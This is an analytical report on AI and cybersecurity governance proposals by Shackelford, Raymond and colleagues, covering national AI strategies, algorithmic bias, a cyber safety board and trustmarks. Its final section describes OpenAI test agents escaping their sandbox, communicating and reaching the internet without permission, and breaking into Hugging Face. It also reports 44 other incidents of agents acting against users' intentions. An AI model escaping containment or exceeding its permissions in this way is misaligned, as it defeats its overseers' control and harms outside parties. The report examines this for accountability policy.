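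They also questioned the value of national plans for a technology that crosses borders. They argued that separate efforts by cities, nations, regions and companies can be a strength only if the parties coordinate, and that gridlock is more likely otherwise. They suspected that AI was too narrow a subject for its own strategy. They also noted that no one knew what effect the older cybersecurity strategies had had, which is a discouraging precedent for governments now writing AI strategies.

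The team's sharpest criticism was that national strategies often overlooked how technology companies do business. These companies depend on clicks and growth, and their typical business model doesn't take human rights or personal autonomy into account. A government can write at length about privacy in its plan without changing the incentives that make companies collect so much data.

Japan had brought business into its strategy through a council that included the chairman of Toyota, and France and Germany were planning joint research. Shackelford and colleagues wrote that one could call such arrangements polycentric, but conceded that this does not necessarily make them "more robust or successful than other governance models". Their comparison couldn't show whether polycentric governance, the program's main idea, works better, because it covered documents from a single level of government,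 and polycentric theory is largely about how different organizations and levels of government affect each other. They recommended comparing national strategies with those of cities, states and companies, which would come closer to testing the theory.

### Has the convergence lasted?

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, made a similar comparison with a better method. They read 74 national strategies and recorded whether each goal, approach or principle was present, so repeating a point didn't give a long document more weight than a short one. They also sorted the strategies by year, which allowed them to check for convergence, meaning whether the strategies became more alike over time. The 2022 article could show only that its documents were alike, because it treated them as a single group.

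Ethical AI use appeared in 68 of the 74 strategies and support for national research in 71. But only 23 had human rights as a goal, and public consultation and legislation each appeared in fewer than 30. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence". They warn of ethics washing, in which governments adopt ethical language without following through. Shackelford and colleagues therefore saw real agreement, but mostly on general terms. Counting words can also give a different result from identifying goals. "Security" was one of the most common words in the 2022 study, but only 15 of the 74 strategies had national security as a goal, although some governments may cover it in separate defense plans.

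The trend over time is less certain. Mentions of explainable and reliable AI rose after 2020, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and no other year has more than 12, so a few documents can change the apparent trend. Faveri and Bhasin also had to leave out 11 strategies that weren't in English.

Their comparison included regional strategies, which makes it relevant to nested governance. African countries' strategies closely matched the African Union's, possibly because governments with little AI expertise borrowed from it. The match was weaker in the Nordic-Baltic region, whose joint strategy is mostly a declaration of values. Faveri and Bhasin infer that a regional strategy has to be fairly specific to influence national ones. The African evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the African Union's strategy dates from July 2024, according to *Data Governance for Generative and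 Agentic AI* (2026), and can't have shaped earlier national plans. Even if governments did borrow from the strategy, that wouldn't show they felt legally bound by it.

Official declarations have the same weakness. By 2025 almost all countries had endorsed some form of AI principles, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In February 2026 the United States, China, the EU and every G7 country endorsed the Delhi Declaration at a summit in India, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and ThePrint quotes it as describing its guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". For customary law, this may be worse than silence, because a state's failure to object can sometimes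 count as acceptance, whereas these governments put on record that they were not accepting an obligation.

At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Under the UN General Assembly's test, a customary rule does not bind a state that clearly and persistently objected while the rule was forming. Kratsios's remark is too general to exempt the United States from any particular rule, but it suggests how the current administration would respond to one.

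A treaty is a more direct route because it binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have signed it. It is the only treaty among the international instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares. The OECD's AI principles, which Shackelford and colleagues considered the most developed international document of their kind, now have 47 adherents, up from 40, but are still not binding.

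*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told the UN in September 2026 that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue". Two months later a UN committee voted on a much milder text, a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. The United States and the EU had both objected to it. The dispute was over the UN's role, so governments that all endorse transparency and fairness may still disagree about where to decide what those principles require.

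## What do the authors propose for managing AI risk and holding people accountable?

The group's suggestions about who should answer when an AI system harms someone are scattered over several articles, and many concern cybersecurity. The article that deals most directly with AI, *Building a Better HAL 9000*, is also one of the earliest. In it, Raymond, Young and Shackelford (2018) asked how algorithms absorb human prejudice and what the law should do about it.

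### How bias becomes fixed

Raymond and colleagues take one example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a bank uses an algorithm to recommend which mortgages to approve. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, but approvals for black applicants fall anyway. Nobody programmed the algorithm to do this. It learned from decades of decisions by a discriminatory industry, and other facts about applicants correlate with race closely enough to reproduce the old pattern. Raymond and colleagues point out that software that finds such a pattern is working well, so blaming the programmer may be unfair as well as useless.

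The bias can then reinforce itself. Raymond and colleagues treat the software, the people who act on its output and the data they produce as one learning system, and predictive policing is their main case. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the police send 60 officers to one and 40 to the other, and each officer records one offense a week. The records will show 60% of the crime in the first neighborhood. An algorithm that assigns officers by recorded crime will send 60 of them there again, and next year's records will seem to confirm that assignment.

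The article also describes "elided agency", where a decision someone used to be responsible for starts to look like a fact of life. A loan officer who turns down an applicant may have to defend the choice, but when software does it, the bank can blame the algorithm. Secrecy makes this excuse easier, because companies present their results with the authority of social science while keeping the data and methods to themselves, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

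The article also cites evidence in favor of algorithms. In a study of hiring, managers who overrode job test results picked workers who left sooner and produced less.

### Why the market may not correct it

Raymond and colleagues doubt that many customers can walk away from companies that treat them unfairly, because data is now "the price of admission for many basic services". They describe Lenddo, a lender of very small loans that asked borrowers for their social media and email logins and reserved the right to tell their friends and family if they failed to repay. Lenddo's customers often had no other way to borrow, which made these terms hard to refuse. Even careful, well-informed consumers can't keep up with the license agreements on all the software they use.

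Another problem is that the person harmed is often not the customer. The bank chooses the mortgage software, so a wrongly rejected applicant can't respond by refusing to buy it. If the software also saves the bank money, competition could lead other banks to adopt it and spread the bias.

Lawsuits are also difficult. Workers who suspect discrimination rarely have direct evidence, so American employment law lets them make a basic case and then requires the employer to give a legitimate reason for its decision. This works only if the employer knows the reason. In an experiment the article cites, Carnegie Mellon researchers simulated Google users visiting job sites. Google showed an advertisement for coaching toward "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the women. The difference doesn't show whether the cause was lawful ad targeting or unlawful discrimination.

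### What they would require

Raymond and colleagues want regulators to look at what the use of data does to people. In their view, neither consent nor transparency is enough, since people click "agree" without reading and a company can build a detailed profile of someone entirely from public information. Where an algorithm could discriminate, they would require three things:

- It has to meet the standards of social and statistical science. Someone is accountable for it, outsiders can audit it, and other researchers can replicate its results.
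- Its user has to be able to explain each outcome and the process behind it, including how the system weighed different factors.
- People and institutions can challenge the outcome, which also helps designers find their mistakes.

They would not ban every use of race or sex. A diagnostic system may need to use a patient's race, for example, because black patients have a higher risk of sickle cell disease.

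Explanation is the hardest of these to provide. The article reports that it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network rejected someone, whereas a decision tree is much easier to inspect. Taken literally, the requirement would keep most modern AI out of lending and hiring, a consequence the article doesn't discuss. Auditing looks more practical, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers found the gap in Google's advertising without access to the system that produced it.

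Enforcement is the weak point. The Federal Trade Commission had acted against a credit card company for failing to disclose that it rated customers as riskier if they used their cards to pay for marriage counseling. But Raymond and colleagues expected no comprehensive regulation outside the EU for the foreseeable future, so they asked companies to lead in building ethical norms. They suggested copying the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks.

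Voluntary sharing puts a lot of trust in companies that the same article accuses of avoiding responsibility for the problem. The analogy with cybersecurity is also flawed, because companies that share news of an attack have a common enemy, while a bank that reports bias in its own lending gives rejected applicants evidence they could use to sue it. The authors concede that polycentric governance is "far from a perfect fit" for big data and machine learning. A legal duty to audit would fit their diagnosis better than voluntary sharing.

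### One strategy instead of several

In their 2022 comparison of national AI strategies, Shackelford and colleagues questioned whether governments should write separate strategies for AI and cybersecurity at all. They suggested that a single strategy for data and internet governance might be better. They worried that officials who plan for one technology at a time will always be reacting to the latest one, such as blockchain or quantum computing, and will miss how the technologies together affect security and human rights.

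This is more a suggestion than a plan, since they didn't specify the strategy's goals. The fields do overlap. For example, a thief who steals the medical records a hospital used to train its AI causes a privacy problem, a security problem and an AI problem. But one document wouldn't remove the conflicts between these fields, since privacy officials want companies to collect less data and AI developers want more. Some AI risks, such as a system ignoring its instructions, also have little to do with data governance.

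Raymond also objects to data silos. In an article that the Kelley School of Business published around 2024, she said that "without data, there is no AI" and that regulations from many different places keep data apart. She said governments should "let smart people share data among themselves" in some key areas.

That is a little surprising because she co-wrote the 2018 article, which attributed much of the danger to companies combining data sets, including public ones. The two positions are compatible if the law controls what people do with combined data. For example, the law could let a hospital network pool scans to detect cancer but bar an insurer from using them to set prices. Without such limits, breaking down the silos would make it easier to build the profiles that worried her in 2018.

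### Three tools from cybersecurity

The group's best-developed cybersecurity tool is a proposed board that would investigate serious incidents the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Shackelford and Austin Brady took up the idea in a 2018 article, *Is it Time for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board?*, after large breaches at Equifax and Yahoo. Investigators would collect evidence, on site if necessary, work out why the attack succeeded, and recommend ways for other companies to prevent similar attacks.

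The idea was not new. The Jackson School of International Studies' *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity* traces many of the recommendations to a 2014 report from a National Science Foundation workshop. It also says that an earlier advocate of such a board liked the NTSB's rule that information companies submit to an investigation can't be used to enforce the law against them. Victims of a cyberattack might be more candid under that rule.

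In 2021 Shackelford and Chris Hart, a former chair of the NTSB, urged Congress to create the board. According to the summary from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, they admitted that no single reform could make large breaches as rare as plane crashes. Shackelford also thought states could act without Congress. In Tanium's *Why We're Still Debating an NTSB for Cyberattacks*, he proposed that governors set up boards with experts from the attorney general's office, the police and state regulators. The idea is very polycentric, but it would weaken the protection that makes companies candid, because the attorney general's office also sues them.

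The federal government tried a version of this in 2021, when President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) called for Congress to write the board into law and protect it from political calculation, and Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that it needed independence from both industry and government. These concerns proved justified in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

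Another tool is the legal standard of "reasonable" security, which Shackelford, Anne Boustead and a third author examine in *Defining 'Reasonable' Cybersecurity*, an article on lessons from state law. Many states require companies to take reasonable measures to protect the personal data they hold, but don't list those measures. After a breach, a court or regulator asks whether a sensible company in the same position would have done more. For example, if a safeguard costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%, it prevents an average of $40,000 in losses a year, and a company that skipped it will have trouble defending itself.

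The standard has to specify which precautions are required, because most organizations already take some. In a survey reported in Black Hat's *The Case For A National Cybersecurity Safety Board* (2021), the slides for a conference talk, about 88% of organizations outside critical infrastructure said they took steps to prevent incidents. One possible benchmark is the voluntary federal cybersecurity framework, which the slides discuss together with negligence. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized framework a defense against some lawsuits over breaches.

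*Cyber Silent Spring*, by Shackelford, Raymond and two colleagues, proposes using trustmarks to inform consumers and investors about the security, privacy and sustainability of connected devices. A trustmark is a label showing that a product has met a standard, like the energy label on a refrigerator. This approach relies on buyers instead of courts. Labels would let buyers recognize a secure device, but they might still not pay extra to prevent attacks on someone else.

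The group developed all three tools for networks and devices, so they are precedents for AI. The board probably transfers best, because knowing what caused an incident is useful in any field. "Reasonable" is harder to define for advanced AI, because only a few companies develop it and their practices change every few months. A label can also become outdated quickly, since a developer can update a model the week after it passes the test.

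### Work with government and industry

In 2024 Shackelford, Raymond and their Kelley colleague Sagar Samtani also began working on AI standards as Indiana University's co-leads in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just formed. The Kelley School of Business said they would help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI and making policy about it. Their theory favors this kind of arrangement, in which companies, universities and nonprofits work on shared standards alongside a federal agency. It also depended on that agency's priorities. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

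Kelley also announced that Shackelford's students would work with Microsoft's Responsible AI Team on a survey of proposed state AI laws. A good survey could help show whether states learn from each other's laws. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, so the survey would be more useful if the students published their data.

The other projects Kelley described mostly treat AI as part of a larger subject. Shackelford and the economist Jeff Prince wrote a book on the metaverse with a chapter on AI, and Shackelford and Raymond were editing a series on the "knowledge commons", the ways communities manage shared information. This broader focus is at least consistent with their complaint about strategies for a single technology.

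### A test: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The analysis applying the group's proposals to this case is this report's own, not the group's.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company made the connection on July 20, notified Hugging Face and went public on July 21. It also says that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but that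 the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand how significant this was.

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes this kind of safety evaluation. OpenAI said it spoke to law enforcement and other authorities. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so its laws put a clearer duty to disclose on the victims of hacking than on a company whose AI does the hacking. This is good evidence for the 2022 article's complaint about treating AI and cybersecurity separately.

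Several investigations followed. Hugging Face hired outside forensic experts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the most independent investigation of the agents' behavior. For its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR said the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

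California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

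An independent safety board could have improved on this mostly through access. It could have demanded both the evidence from Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's records of its agents. It could also have stayed longer than six days. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A board with legal powers could do all this without the company's permission, and the company couldn't edit the result.

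It could also have looked at other companies. A METR report that drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A lawsuit against one lab is a poor way to learn about this problem if, as OpenAI says, every lab has it.

But a board modeled on the NTSB would probably have acted too late to prevent the intrusion, because the NTSB starts work after a crash. Slides on a "cyber NTSB" from Columbia University recommend adding a system for reporting near misses, like aviation's. The warning signs in May were a near miss. A similar proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. Another House bill would require security audits by accredited auditors, according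 to Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

The group's other tools would have helped less. A trustmark would have been irrelevant because the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. A standard of reasonable care is directly relevant to whether OpenAI should have run these tests with weaker safeguards. But courts often look at what other companies do, and if every lab takes similar risks, OpenAI's conduct may look normal. A board's findings could help courts set a higher standard than common industry practice.

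A board also couldn't make anyone pay. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants restitution, profits and binding orders. These remedies depend on evidence, and could be harder to win if a rule kept the board's evidence from enforcers. In aviation, regulators and courts avoid this problem by gathering their own evidence while the NTSB investigates causes. An AI board would need the same separation, which is a good reason not to staff it from the attorney general's office.

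OpenAI wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That may be accurate, but it is close to the excuse that Raymond and colleagues warned about in 2018. People at OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and how to respond to the signs in May, and the company can answer for those decisions.
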